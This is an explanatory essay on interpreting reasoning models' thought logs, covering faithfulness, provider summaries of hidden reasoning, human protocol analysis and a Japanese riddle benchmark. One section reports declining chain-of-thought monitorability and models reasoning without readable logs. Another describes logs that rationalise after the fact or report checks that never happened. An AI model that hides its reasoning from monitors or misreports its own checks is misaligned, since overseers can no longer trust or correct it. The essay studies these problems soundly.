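# Reading the thought logs of reasoning models as evidence of how they judge their own candidate answers

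## What a thought log is and what readers try to learn from it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long working text before it gives its answer. Researchers call that text a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or a thought log. OpenAI's developer guide gives a length of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Most of a log works through the problem, but in some passages the model assesses its own work. For example, it writes down an answer, adds that something looks off, and tries again. Researchers collect and label such passages to learn how a model judges its own answers before it gives a final one.

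Take a small puzzle. A snail climbs a wall 12 metres high; each day it climbs 4 metres, and each night it slips back 2. On which day does it reach the top? Here is an invented log, far shorter than a real one:

> It gains 4 m by day and loses 2 m by night, so 2 m every 24 hours. 12 / 2 = 6, so it gets there on day 6. Hmm, wait. It can't slip back once it's at the top. After 4 nights it sits at 8 m, and on day 5 it climbs another 4, which makes 12. So day 5. Yes, day 5.

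The model then answers "day 5", which is correct.

"Day 6" and "day 5" are candidate answers, which are possible answers to the whole problem that appear in the log before the final answer. "2 m every 24 hours" is only an intermediate result. A model endorses a candidate when it gives it as the final answer, so the "Yes, day 5" inside the log is not yet an endorsement. If the model wrote all of this and then answered "day 6", that would be a verification failure, in which the right answer appears in the log but the final answer is wrong. If the model had written "Of course, that's it!" about day 6, the log would contain a false insight, which is a confident announcement of a discovery that is wrong.

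Psychologists split metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, into monitoring and control. Monitoring is keeping track of how the thinking is going, and control is using that information to check, continue or stop. "Hmm, wait" reads like monitoring, while the new calculation after it and the stop after "Yes, day 5" read like control. Both terms describe functions here and don't imply that the model experiences anything.

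Whether the log can be read that way depends on its faithfulness, meaning how far it reflects the process that produced the answer. People often tell snail puzzles by giving the tempting wrong answer first and then correcting it. A model trained on such tellings might write "day 6" and "wait" to imitate them, even though its internal computation favoured day 5 from the first line. Or the model might really have arrived at 6 and changed its answer after the objection. The log would be the same in both cases. Faithfulness can also vary from sentence to sentence, because the model reads what it has written as it goes and may use only some of it. The "wait" could have no effect on the answer, while the model uses the line about 8 metres to calculate it. Researchers test faithfulness by altering the prompt or the log and observing what happens to the answer.

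### Three claims about one passage

A reader who finds "Hmm, wait" in a log can make three kinds of claim. The textual claim is that the log contains a doubt about day 6. The behavioural claim is that the model acts as if it doubted day 6, because it goes on searching. The representational claim is that something inside the model marks day 6 as doubtful. Each later claim needs evidence that the one before it did not, but people move from one to the next without noticing, partly because doing so is usually harmless with human speakers.

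Even the textual claim is hard to establish, because phrases that seem to express doubt don't always do so. In "wait, there's a quicker way", the word "wait" expresses no doubt about the answer, and "let me double-check" may be a doubt or a routine. Supporting the claim therefore requires a written rule for what counts as a doubt, and a second reader who applies the rule independently and mostly agrees with the first. It also requires the model's actual words, which are often unavailable.

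For the behavioural claim, a reader has to look at what comes next. In the snail log the model recalculates and changes its candidate, which fits. But it might have recalculated anyway; some models go over everything twice. What matters is a comparison across many logs:

$$P(\text{new candidate} \mid \text{written doubt}) \quad \text{against} \quad P(\text{new candidate} \mid \text{no written doubt})$$

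Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model proposes a new candidate answer in 40 of 100 logs that contain a written doubt and in 38 of 100 that don't. Then doubts are barely related to whether the model tries another answer. If the figures are 40 and 5, the model does behave differently when it writes a doubt. But hard problems may produce both more doubts and more changes of answer, so it is better to run the same model on the same problem many times and compare those logs. Even if the gap remains, the words "Hmm, wait" may cause the search or merely accompany it. To find out which, a researcher has to delete them and let the model continue from there.

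Testing the representational claim requires looking at the network's hidden states, the large arrays of numbers it computes at every token, instead of the text. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from those numbers, such as whether the candidate just written is correct. If a probe trained on other problems classifies "day 6" as probably wrong, that supports the claim, as long as the hidden states come from before the word "wait" appears. Otherwise the probe may only be detecting that word. Hidden states can also contain information that the model doesn't use. To show that the model *relies on* this signal, a researcher must change it and see whether the search changes too.

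A simpler test, which needs no probe, is to cut the log off right after "day 6" and make the model answer at once. If this forced answer is usually 5, the model did not favour the candidate it had just written down. The forced answer is still behaviour, but readers could not have learned it from the log alone.

A model may also doubt a candidate answer without writing the doubt in its log. It may drop the candidate and recalculate without comment, or its hidden states may indicate low confidence in "day 6" while the log goes on to give "day 6" as the answer. The absence of written doubt is therefore poor evidence that the model was confident.

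### Which text a researcher can get

All of this assumes that the reader has the log. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose trained parameters are free to download, has both the raw text and the hidden states. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks providers who serve the model through a chat API to return the raw log unless the request excludes it. OpenAI also notes there that its own hosted models will not offer the raw log for the time being.

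Anthropic has gradually restricted access to its models' reasoning. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it returned the reasoning as text and encrypted only the passages that its safety systems had flagged. With Claude 4, it began returning summaries instead. According to Anthropic's migration guide, a different model writes these summaries, and the model that did the thinking never sees them. Under the company's current documentation, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw log. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return a summary by default. On Opus 4.7 and later models, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the thinking field is empty unless the customer requests the summary. Each response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer can pass back to the model but cannot read. On several recent models, a request to write out the reasoning in the answer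 instead may be refused.

The same page describes Claude as a model that tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. Someone studying self-evaluation would want to see these steps, but customers have to rely on the company's description of them.

OpenAI also keeps the logs of its hosted models private. Its current guide, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, states that reasoning tokens are not visible to customers and that the reasoning a developer carries over from one call to the next stays opaque. An earlier edition, *Reasoning models*, written around GPT-5.5, offered a summary to customers who opted in. Some first had to verify their organisation, and the level of detail depended on the model and the setting. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives only "for safety" as the reason for showing just summaries. Anthropic's stated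 reason, preventing misuse, is similarly brief.

Google's arrangement is much the same. Developers who use Gemini 3 or 2.5 models can switch on "thought summaries", which condense what the company calls the model's raw thoughts. Only the summary leaves the system, and an encrypted "thought signature" preserves the reasoning between turns. SpaceXSI (better known as xAI), the maker of Grok, provides summaries for grok-4.7, according to SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, and also returns the reasoning itself only in encrypted form.

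Sometimes a developer doesn't receive even a summary of the model's reasoning. In the thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply relaying the company's internal view described such gaps for its o3 models as known and expected under some conditions, especially when the request gives the model tools. Google also warns in *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese edition of its developer guide, that a summary can be empty or absent. A missing summary therefore doesn't show that the model didn't reason. The number of reasoning tokens is better evidence, although it shows only how much the model wrote, not what it wrote. OpenAI reports this number with each response, and in its guide's sample, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens went to reasoning.

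### What a summary can remove

A summary of the snail log can be accurate and still leave out evidence of how the model judged its answers. "The snail reaches the top on day 5, because it does not slip on the last day" omits the abandoned candidate. "The model considered day 5 and day 6 and settled on day 5" includes both candidates but not the fact that the wrong one came first. "The model first estimated day 6, then corrected itself" gives the order but omits the hesitation, so a reader cannot tell whether the doubt came before the new calculation or only after it had produced a different number. That timing is most of what researchers studying monitoring and control could learn from the log.

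Anthropic promises that its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of the thinking, which is the right standard for a customer who wants to follow the solution. But a candidate the model rejected is, almost by definition, not a key idea of the solution, so a good summary can leave it out.

Summaries can also mislead by what they contain. In SpaceXSI's sample, grok-4.7 works out the speed at which a projectile hits the ground, and the summary includes the sentence "Yes, that makes sense" near the end. This sentence may reproduce a check in the raw log, or the summariser may have added it as connecting prose. The sample doesn't settle which, so a coder who labels it a check could be wrong. OpenAI's sample summary, on the capital of France, has an "I" who wants to keep things brief, so the first person doesn't show whether the words are the model's or the summariser's. One sample in Anthropic's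 documentation, on the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, consists of an instruction to use Euclid's algorithm and four lines of arithmetic, with no doubts. The companies chose these samples to illustrate their manuals, so they aren't evidence of how often summaries add or drop anything. But the samples do show that the companies present logs differently, so anyone who compares "hesitation" across Claude, Grok and GPT on such texts is partly comparing summarisers.

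A doubt in a summary is weak evidence of a doubt in the log, and the absence of one is barely evidence of anything. Counts of "wait", or of candidates per log, are meaningless when readers have only the summary.

Providing only a summary of the log limits experiments more than it limits reading. To test whether a written doubt matters, a researcher must cut or edit the log and let the model continue from the altered version. Editing a summary has no effect, because the model never used the summary. Anthropic specifies that its servers ignore any text a customer places in the empty thinking field and rebuild the original reasoning from the encrypted copy. Researchers outside the companies can therefore test the behavioural claim on hosted models mainly through final answers, and can test the representational claim only on models with open weights. Applying a result from an open model to the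 strongest closed ones needs separate support.

### Whether the raw log stays readable

Companies can read the raw logs of their own models, but that access is less useful if the logs become less informative. OpenAI defines monitorability as the degree to which people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra, then the company's most capable model, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo quoted the model's safety card as calling the decrease "substantial" compared with previous models.

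Those tests concern misbehaviour, so they don't measure whether a model writes down its doubts about a sum. A log could become less useful for catching sabotage while staying just as informative about rejected candidates. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives a more direct reason for concern. It found that better base models and some changes of architecture improve models' ability to reason without writing a log. A model that can solve the snail puzzle without a log doesn't need to write "day 6" before settling on "day 5", and any weighing of candidates then leaves no text to code. Pachocki and colleagues treat this ability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but they expect logs to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

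People outside the company also worry about architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs the same layers of the network repeatedly and so can do more computation between one written token and the next. According to Fortune, safety experts feared that other companies would copy the design and push it further, until humans could not understand the reasoning steps at all. The experts did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow.

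## The theory of verbal reports and whether it carries over to models

Psychologists were using what people say while thinking as evidence long before reasoning models existed. Their main method is protocol analysis, in which a researcher asks someone to think aloud while solving a problem, records the talk, and codes the transcript (the protocol) statement by statement. The theory behind it comes from K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University. At least one study of model logs explicitly draws on this approach. In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave Japanese children's riddles to 38 language models and analysed logs "in the spirit of protocol analysis". Whether the theory justifies this depends on what it assumes about the speaker.

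### What people can report while they think

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, noted that psychologists of the day distrusted what subjects said about their own thinking, yet accepted other speech as data without question, such as a "yes" to a picture or the solution to a puzzle. They wanted to treat all of it alike. In their view, a remark halfway through a problem is a piece of behaviour, like a reaction time or an eye movement, and the researcher needs a theory of how the subject came to produce it. They explicitly did not assume that such a remark describes the subject's mental processes correctly.

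In their theory, short-term memory holds only the few items, perhaps four, that a person is currently attending to, or "heeding". Long-term memory holds far more, but a person must bring an item back into short-term memory to report it. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head holds, at different moments, the 7, the 45, the carried 3 and the intermediate product 315, and can report each of them. Adding 3 and 4 leaves no intermediate steps to report, because the sum comes out of long-term memory in one step. The same is true of recognising a face and of any skill that practice has made automatic, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner.

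Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation by how much work lies between the thought and the words:

- At Level 1, the person says aloud something that is already in words, such as the digits in a sum.
- At Level 2, the person puts something non-verbal, such as an image, into words. This takes time but adds no new content.
- At Level 3, the person has to do something extra: pick out thoughts of one kind, as drivers do when a researcher asks them to name every hazard, or work out something they weren't attending to, such as the reason for a move.

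The theory predicts that Level 1 leaves thinking unchanged, Level 2 may slow it down, and Level 3 can change it. Most of the studies Ericsson and Simon reviewed fit these predictions. In an experiment by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while they learned which feature of a pair of letters marked the right choice, and 20 worked in silence. Those who talked solved about as many problems but took roughly 50% longer. Newell and Simon compared seven people who talked their way through logic proofs with 64 who didn't, and found that both groups explored the same parts of the problem, dead ends included, about equally often. Having to give reasons did change how people thought in a study by Gagné and Smith, who made them justify every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player shifts disks between pegs. Those people needed fewer moves and did much better on a harder version afterwards.

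This is why the theory treats thinking aloud as better evidence than later explanation. A person who talks while working draws on short-term memory. A person who explains afterwards has to retrieve the episode from long-term memory, which loses some of it and mixes in other episodes, and a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" encourages them to theorize instead of remember. How the report is prompted also matters. If a researcher asks whether someone used X as a subgoal, a "yes" is weak evidence, because a person can say yes without remembering anything. Naming X in answer to "Which subgoals did you use?" is better evidence, and an unprompted "I was first trying to get X" is better still. By this ranking, the unprompted "Hmm, wait" in the snail log would be better evidence than a model's "yes" when a user asks afterwards whether it had doubted day 6.

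Some of the older findings concern self-evaluation directly. Ericsson studied people solving the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. Each time subjects reversed a pair of moves, they also said something negative about the original moves. The behavioural claim requires this link between spoken doubt and a change of course. But Klinger found that people handling physical puzzles often said "Yep" or "Dammit" about attempts they had never described, so a listener could hear the verdict without knowing which candidate it was about. People also tend to stop talking when a problem becomes very demanding, which is when their judgement of a candidate would be most interesting.

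In 1980 Ericsson and Simon left the rules for dividing and coding a transcript to separate papers. Their book *Protocol Analysis* (revised edition, 1993) is the standard reference for the method. Usually, a coder analyses the task before reading any transcript and lists the intermediate results and moves that a solver could produce. The coder then divides the transcript into short statements of roughly one idea each and labels each from that list, relying as little as possible on later statements. For the snail puzzle, the list would include "2 m every 24 hours", "8 m after 4 nights" and the candidates day 5 and day 6. Starting from the task gives the coder a check that doesn't depend on the speaker, because a stated subgoal that could not have helped with the problem is suspicious. This procedure works as well on a model's log as on a transcript of speech, but the theory that justifies it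 is harder to apply to models.

### When people explain themselves

Three years before that article, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that when asked why they chose something, they come up with a plausible cause and report that. In one study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer asked about it.

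Nisbett and Wilson also relied on a 1931 experiment by Maier. Subjects had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hard solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When subjects got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically had the idea within 45 seconds. They explained it with remarks like "It just dawned on me", and even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the hint. Before the real hint, Maier showed some subjects a useless one, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the real hint had helped.

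A study by Nisbett and Bellows suggests where such explanations come from. Subjects read a long file on a job applicant, rated her, and reported how each of several facts had influenced their ratings. Observers who never saw the file guessed what influence such facts would have. The two sets of answers correlated at .77 to .99. For ratings of intelligence, both groups were accurate, with correlations to the real effects of .94 for the subjects' reports and .98 for the observers' guesses. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the subjects' reports correlated −.31, .14 and .11 with the real effects, and the observers did no better. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were drawing on the same common beliefs about what influences people, which are sometimes correct. Critics later reanalysed the data and found signs that the subjects had some access to what had influenced them.

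This study led Nisbett and Wilson to a standard that is also useful outside psychology. Even a correct report shows that someone is aware of a cause only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has just a general description of the situation.

Ericsson and Simon replied that the questions were at fault. If shoppers never attended to the position of the stockings, then position was never in short-term memory, and they had to infer an answer to "Why did you choose that pair?" Such questions called for what Ericsson and Simon termed Level 3 reports, often in retrospect, which their theory predicts will be poor. They also pointed to a rarely cited detail of Maier's results, that the subjects who forgot the hint were those who described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who recalled more than one step mentioned the hint.

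The reply works for thinking aloud, and Nisbett and Wilson allowed for it. They granted that their studies did not show that people could never be accurate, for instance if interrupted partway through the process, and that people know what they are attending to and which intermediate results they have reached. One of Maier's subjects, a psychology professor, described an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson were willing to believe that he had the image and that it might have helped, but they denied that it was the process by which he solved the problem.

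So the two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both would accept "8 m after 4 nights" from a person solving the snail puzzle, but would be wary of "I dropped day 6 because it felt too easy". The second statement is a claim about a cause, which is no easier to observe when the person reports it during the work. Much of what interests readers of thought logs is also claims about causes.

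### From a human speaker to a model

The first difference is that a reasoning model reads its own log as it works, so the log is part of the computation. In the cases Ericsson and Simon trusted most, the person would have thought much the same in silence. Researchers can't use Karpf's design to check that writing the log was harmless, because a model without a log may be worse at the task.

That makes a log more valuable than speech in one respect. If the line about 8 metres is an input to the later calculation, a reader is seeing material the model used. But the theory also needs a bottleneck. It holds that people can report what passes through short-term memory because so little fits there at once. A model's text isn't that kind of bottleneck, because at each new token the model can also draw on hidden states it computed at earlier tokens, and these carry information that never appeared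 in words. However, an ordinary model can't run an unlimited chain of dependent steps inside one token, so a long enough calculation has to go through the text. The theory therefore carries over best to intermediate results in problems too long for the model to solve without writing out steps. A model that can do the snail puzzle in one pass is more like an adult adding 3 and 4. Unlike the adult, it may still write several lines of working, and those lines need not have produced the answer.

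Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding logs that end in correct answers, regardless of whether the logs accurately describe the model's processes. This reward probably favours correct working, because a false intermediate result tends to spoil the answer, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to remarks about the work. If writing "wait" makes a model more likely to recalculate, and recalculating makes it more likely to be right, training will encourage "wait" whether or not anything inside the model had marked the candidate as doubtful. The word would then work rather like the demand for reasons in the Tower of Hanoi study, improving the thinking that follows without describing what came before.

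The model has also learned its words for doubt and discovery from people. When Grok 4 drops an answer to a riddle, it may write that the answer "feels like a stretch", as a person would. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain themselves with causal theories they have picked up from their culture. Their objection is stronger against models than against people, because a language model has picked up the same theories from an enormous amount of text and could give sensible reasons for dropping a candidate without any access to why it did.

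Their standard also carries over to models. To apply it, a researcher can show a second model the riddle and the candidate, but not the log, and ask why a solver might reject that candidate. If its guesses predict the first model's behaviour as well as the reasons in the log do, the log gives no evidence of special access. If the log predicts better, for example because it contains an objection that also determines which candidates the model rejects later, the difference needs explaining. That result wouldn't reveal the hidden states, but it would rule out the simplest explanation, that the stated reason is only what anyone would have said.

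An older worry about verbal reports is that people may hold back in front of an experimenter. Ericsson and Simon also cite a study by Silveira in which people who wrote their ideas down evaluated and censored them more than people who spoke them. The worry about experimenters is weaker for models, which have none in the room, but training still puts pressure on a model's wording because it shaped all of it.

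### Could the model write the log to fit the answer?

A post-hoc rationalisation is a justification that someone makes up after deciding. If a model settles on an answer first and then writes a log to support it, the log can't tell a reader how the model weighed its candidates. Mizumoto and colleagues argue that their riddle logs don't fit this suspicion, mainly because of the verification failures, which made up between 5% and 39% of the wrong answers of the four models they could check. In steps, the argument runs:

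1. A model that writes a log only to justify a wrong answer A will write text that supports A.
2. In many logs that end in a wrong answer A, the model also writes the correct answer B and passes it by.
3. A log written only to justify A would have no reason to contain B.
4. So the model didn't write these logs only to justify A.

They add that the models keep searching after seeming to find a good answer, and keep producing new candidates when none seems good enough. They say that to fake this, a model would have to know in advance what answer it would reach, which is plausible for easy questions but not for riddles it can't solve. They think it would be unreasonable for a model to fake more than a hundred lines of trial and error.

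The third step is too strong. People who defend a conclusion often bring up the alternatives to dismiss them. A log written to justify "day 6" could well include "one might think day 5, but the snail loses 2 m every night". It would be unlikely to include a full and correct derivation of day 5 with no argument against it. Mizumoto and colleagues found cases in which the model worked out the right answer and then moved on with hardly a word against it. Those cases are much better evidence than the mere presence of the correct answer, because they make the final answer look worse.

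A model may be imitating people's accounts of solving problems, with no intention to report or to deceive. The point about a hundred lines of pretence overlooks this possibility because it assumes that the only alternative to real thinking is deliberate disguise. Little keeps a model's logs short unless training penalises length, and false starts are part of the style it imitates. In one log described by Mizumoto and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash "gives up", "checks the answer" and then, in a delighted tone, gives the answer as a guard dog. The researchers had allowed no lookups, so the model had checked nothing, and its answer was wrong. They call the episode a hallucination, and it also shows that a log can describe a check that never took place.

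They reply to examples like this that a log which is sometimes unfaithful need not always be. They also borrow the philosopher Donald Davidson's point that a reason can cause an action even when other causes contribute. Both points are correct, but they show only that an objection in the log could have influenced the model. Someone who claims that a particular objection made the model drop a particular candidate needs evidence about that objection.

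This matters more than the question of timing. If the model had no answer in mind when it began and reached one by writing the log, the log is not a post-hoc rationalisation of the final answer, but it can still misreport why the model dropped a candidate along the way. The model might write "that doesn't fit the pun" when the word's rarity actually lowered the candidate's chances, just as Maier's subjects solved the problem but credited the wrong hint. Each such sentence in the log would be a small rationalisation of a step just taken, even though the log as a whole came before the answer.

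Mizumoto and colleagues' fallback is that even if a log is only a retrospective account of candidates the model "considered but rejected", a correct answer among them is still one the model failed to recognise. This position is safer because it assumes little more than that the correct answer appears in the log as a candidate. But "failed to recognise" implies slightly more than that, which "failed to endorse" would avoid. If a model lists twenty nouns at random and one happens to be right, it has hardly weighed that noun and rejected it. If it works the noun out, tests it against the riddle and then gives a different answer, "failed to recognise" is a fair description of its behaviour, though it remains open whether its hidden states also marked the noun as wrong.

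### A working tool, or tokens without meaning

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed that readers treat the log as a scratchpad the model uses to get its work done, rather than as a record of its thoughts. Mizumoto and colleagues adopt this view, which they summarise as asking whether readers can detect interesting cognitive behaviour in the log instead of whether the log is faithful. Similarly, an auditor can learn a great deal from an accountant's rough notes even though they don't record everything the accountant thought, especially when the sums are too long to do without notes.

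The comparison also shows the proposal's main weakness for studying self-evaluation. An auditor trusts the columns of figures because the final total depends on them, but it doesn't depend on a "hmm" in the margin. Usefulness is therefore a reason to trust the calculations in a log, but little reason to trust the doubts. METR's defenders can answer that a written doubt might also be useful, as a signal to change direction. This is quite possible, but only experiments that alter the log can show it. "Interesting behaviour" also needs an outside measure, or readers will find whatever resembles their own thinking.

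Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues object to describing the text a model writes before its answer as "reasoning" or "thinking". In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), they argue that this text looks like thinking because models learn from text in which people think, and that rewarding correct final answers doesn't require it to mean what it appears to mean. They suggest that intermediate tokens may help simply by acting as a good prompt, since the model has learned to add text that makes a correct answer more likely. As evidence, they point to small models that learned to solve mazes from the written steps of a search algorithm. These models could reach correct solutions after invalid steps, and training them on steps from unrelated mazes did surprisingly little harm. The researchers also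 think the human terms are harmful because they give users false confidence and lead researchers to pursue "aha moments" that may be only phrasing.

The best answer to Kambhampati and colleagues is that the maze models show what *can* happen, but a large language model has already learned from ordinary text that what follows "8 m after 4 nights" should agree with it, so the usual meaning of the words can influence what comes next. They can reply that agreement between one sentence and the next is still only a fact about text. This matters little for the arithmetic in a log, which a reader can check without knowing anything about what happens inside the model. It is a much more serious problem for "I'm not convinced by day 6", which appears to be about the model itself.

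Their criticism also applies to the labels that coders use. A coder who labels "wait" as "doubt" has already interpreted it, and then reporting that the model "doubted" 40 of its answers makes the representational claim without testing it. Mizumoto and colleagues try to avoid this by defining "metacognitive" in terms of function and behaviour, but they also write of models that lack a "feeling of rightness". A coder could use a plainer label, such as "objection to a candidate", without losing anything that the text can support.

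## Close reading of single logs in the Japanese riddle study

Nazonazo are Japanese children's riddles, mostly one sentence long, whose answers turn on a pun, on numbers read aloud as words, or on the parts of a written character. In *The Nazonazo Benchmark*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proposed them as a test for language models because they are easy to write, they need no specialist knowledge, and developers have little reason to train models on them. They then read the models' logs case by case and reported many in which a model wrote down the right answer but then gave a different one.

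In one riddle, a samurai cuts a person and runs away, and the solver must say where he ran. The solver has to look at the character for samurai, 侍, rather than think about samurai themselves. The left-hand part of the character stands for "person". Removing it leaves 寺, which means "temple", so the samurai ran to a temple.

Mizumoto and colleagues explain such riddles with the representational change account, a psychological theory of insight. In this account, people get stuck because they represent the problem in a way that can't lead to the answer, and they solve it when the representation changes. They may drop a restriction the riddle never imposed (here, that the question is about a man) or break up something they normally see as a whole (here, the character).

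Riddles of this kind suit the study of self-evaluation because a solver who has both "temple" and the trick with the character has very little left to check. A long proof, by contrast, can look doubtful even when it is correct. If a model writes down both the answer and the trick and still moves on, that needs explaining. However, "temple" is also an ordinary guess about where a fugitive might hide, so a model that lists it between "castle" and "mountains" has written the right answer without solving the riddle.

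### The test and the human baseline

The researchers gave 38 models released between 2023 and 2025 a set of 201 riddles from a Japanese riddle website, 159 rated at high-school level and 42 at junior-high level. They told each model that these were riddles and asked for a short answer with no reasons. A response counted as correct if it contained any accepted form of the answer. The January 2026 revision, *Japanese Children's Riddles as a Benchmark for Machine Insight and Metacognition*, reports average accuracy of 17.6% for reasoning models and 7.6% for other models. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

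For comparison, 126 adults from a crowdsourcing site each tried 20 riddles from a pool of 120. They averaged 52.9%, and GPT-5 was the only model with a comparable score.

Few people scored near that average. The most common score was 20 out of 20, and the next most common was 0. Mizumoto and colleagues take this as a sign that some adults are good at insight problems and others aren't, which fits earlier findings on picture puzzles. But the riddles and their answers were on a public website, so some of the people with perfect scores may have known the riddles or looked them up. Each person earned only 33 yen, so some of those who scored 0 may not have tried. The researchers plan to ask future participants how familiar they are with riddles, which would help separate these explanations.

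### Impasses and feelings in the logs

Four models produced usable logs for nearly all the riddles: DeepSeek-R1-0528 (199 logs), Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview (200), Claude Opus 4 (201) and Grok 4 (194). The models chose which language to write their logs in. All of DeepSeek's logs were in Japanese, as were a little more than half of Grok's, about a fifth of Claude's and 6% of Gemini's. Gemini used about 15 lines per riddle in English and about 209 in its 12 Japanese logs, and it got all 12 of those riddles wrong.

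Mizumoto and colleagues found that these logs follow broadly the same course. The model gets stuck, then tries candidates, rejecting some and returning to earlier ideas. It then settles on either the most plausible candidate or one that "feels" convincing. It may check the answer before giving it, after giving it, or not at all. The researchers say this largely parallels how people solve insight problems.

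The study's own phrase counts support the beginning of this sequence only weakly. Gemini's logs contain nine statements that it was stuck, Claude's three and Grok's two. Even if Gemini's nine all came from different logs, they would appear in under 5% of its logs, although it failed on more than 80% of the riddles. The phrase "I'm back to…" is more common, appearing 29 times in Gemini's logs before it restarted a search, and a reader can check the restart in the text. A model can be stuck without writing so, but then the coder is inferring the impasse from a run of failed candidates, which any difficult problem would produce. The rest of the sequence is also hard to contradict because it includes optional steps and allows two ways of choosing an answer.

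The researchers are most interested in phrases about feeling. They sort these by terms from psychology:

- A *feeling of warmth* is a sense of getting closer to the solution. Gemini wrote "feels closest" and, once, "I'm close!"
- A *feeling of rightness* is a sense that an answer is correct. Grok wrote that a candidate "fits perfectly as a pun".
- A *feeling of error* is a sense that something is wrong. Grok wrote "feels forced" and "feels like a stretch", and Claude wrote ten times that something didn't feel quite right.

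Mizumoto and colleagues treat the phrases as signs of functional self-evaluation, not of experience, and say that the logs can't support causal claims. Yet some of their readings are causal, such as that Grok's negative phrases serve as grounds for rejecting candidates and save it effort by ending unpromising lines early. The 2025 version doesn't compare how often Grok drops a candidate with and without such a phrase, so this reading remains a guess.

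Some passages are also hard to classify. On riddle 29, Grok considered chrysanthemum and anemone, found the pun weak, and preferred rose because with rose "you get an 'oh, I see!'" The researchers cite this as a feeling of fit that helped the model pick the right answer. But the sentence describes what a person would feel on hearing the answer, and Grok may have been judging the quality of the pun without having that feeling itself. Similarly, "feels like a stretch" is an everyday way to criticise an explanation and reveals little about the speaker's state. It is safe to say that these passages contain judgements of candidates, but the claim that they report a feeling, even a functional one, depends on reading idioms literally.

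### False insights

Claude Opus 4 used expressions like "Oh! I just…" more than a hundred times over the 201 riddles. On riddle 57 it wrote "Oh! Oh! I think I finally got it!" Grok also made many such announcements. Mizumoto and colleagues report that these announcements rarely led to the correct answer.

Some of their examples of false insight don't fit the term well. "Oh! I just had another realization. What if…" introduces a question, and "This rings a bell" doesn't express a discovery. A coder counting false insights should require a specific candidate and words that present it as the solution. Under that rule, Claude's logs could contain far fewer than a hundred false insights.

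The researchers also note that the models soon dropped most of the ideas they had greeted in this way, often immediately. A model that drops a wrong idea loses only time, while one that goes on to give it as its answer gets the riddle wrong. The 2025 version doesn't count these cases separately, so the number of exclamations can't show how often false confidence produced a wrong answer. It does suggest that "Oh!" in a Claude log was a poor predictor of what Claude would endorse, and perhaps that it often served to open a new attempt.

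In an appendix on future work, the researchers propose tagging insight when the log contains a phrase from a fixed list or, as a substitute, when the model endorses its first correct candidate within one step. The substitute identifies only correct insights, so measuring false insight would require the phrase list.

### Tabasco and parking

Two of the examples of verification failure that Mizumoto and colleagues give come from Claude Opus 4, working in Japanese on junior-high riddles.

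The correct answer to riddle 183 was Tabasco, or *tabasuko* in Japanese. Claude raised this as a possible answer, then broke the word into *ta* and *ko* with *basu* ("bus") in between. *Tako* means "octopus", so the riddle probably involved an octopus and a bus. Claude had found both the answer and the pun, but its next words were "Hmm, maybe that's not it". It then decided to rethink and gave a different final answer.

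The answer to riddle 179 was a parking lot. Claude wrote "Wait! I've got it!" and named it, but then objected that it still didn't connect to "king". The Japanese word is *pākingu*, which ends in *kingu*, the Japanese pronunciation of the English word "king". The riddle presumably used the ordinary Japanese word for a king, *ōsama*. Claude never translated *ōsama* into English, which it had to do to see the pun.

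Mizumoto and colleagues note that in many of their cases the last step was missing, as with the parking lot, while in others the model completed that step and still moved on. They read both as signs of a weak feeling of rightness, but the parking lot case has a simpler explanation. Claude had a candidate but no pun, and a riddle answer without a pun is only a guess. Its objection was mistaken, but refusing to accept the candidate was sensible given what it had worked out. A person who says "parking lot? no, I can't see what that has to do with a king" has failed to solve the riddle but is monitoring their work well.

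Tabasco is much better evidence of a problem with self-evaluation, because the model had already found the answer and explained it correctly. Even so, the log does not fully support the researchers' claim that the model missed the answer because it lacked a feeling of rightness. The log shows only that the model expressed a doubt without giving a reason and then acted in line with it. This could have happened in at least two ways. Perhaps nothing inside the model marked Tabasco as better than the earlier candidates. Or perhaps the hidden states did mark Tabasco as better, but Claude wrote "Hmm, maybe that's not it" because its logs so often continue that way after a candidate, and the doubt then led it away from the answer. In that case, the model's evaluation would have been sound, but a habit of wording would have overridden it. Making the model answer immediately after the explanation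 of *ta*, *basu* and *ko* would help distinguish between these possibilities.

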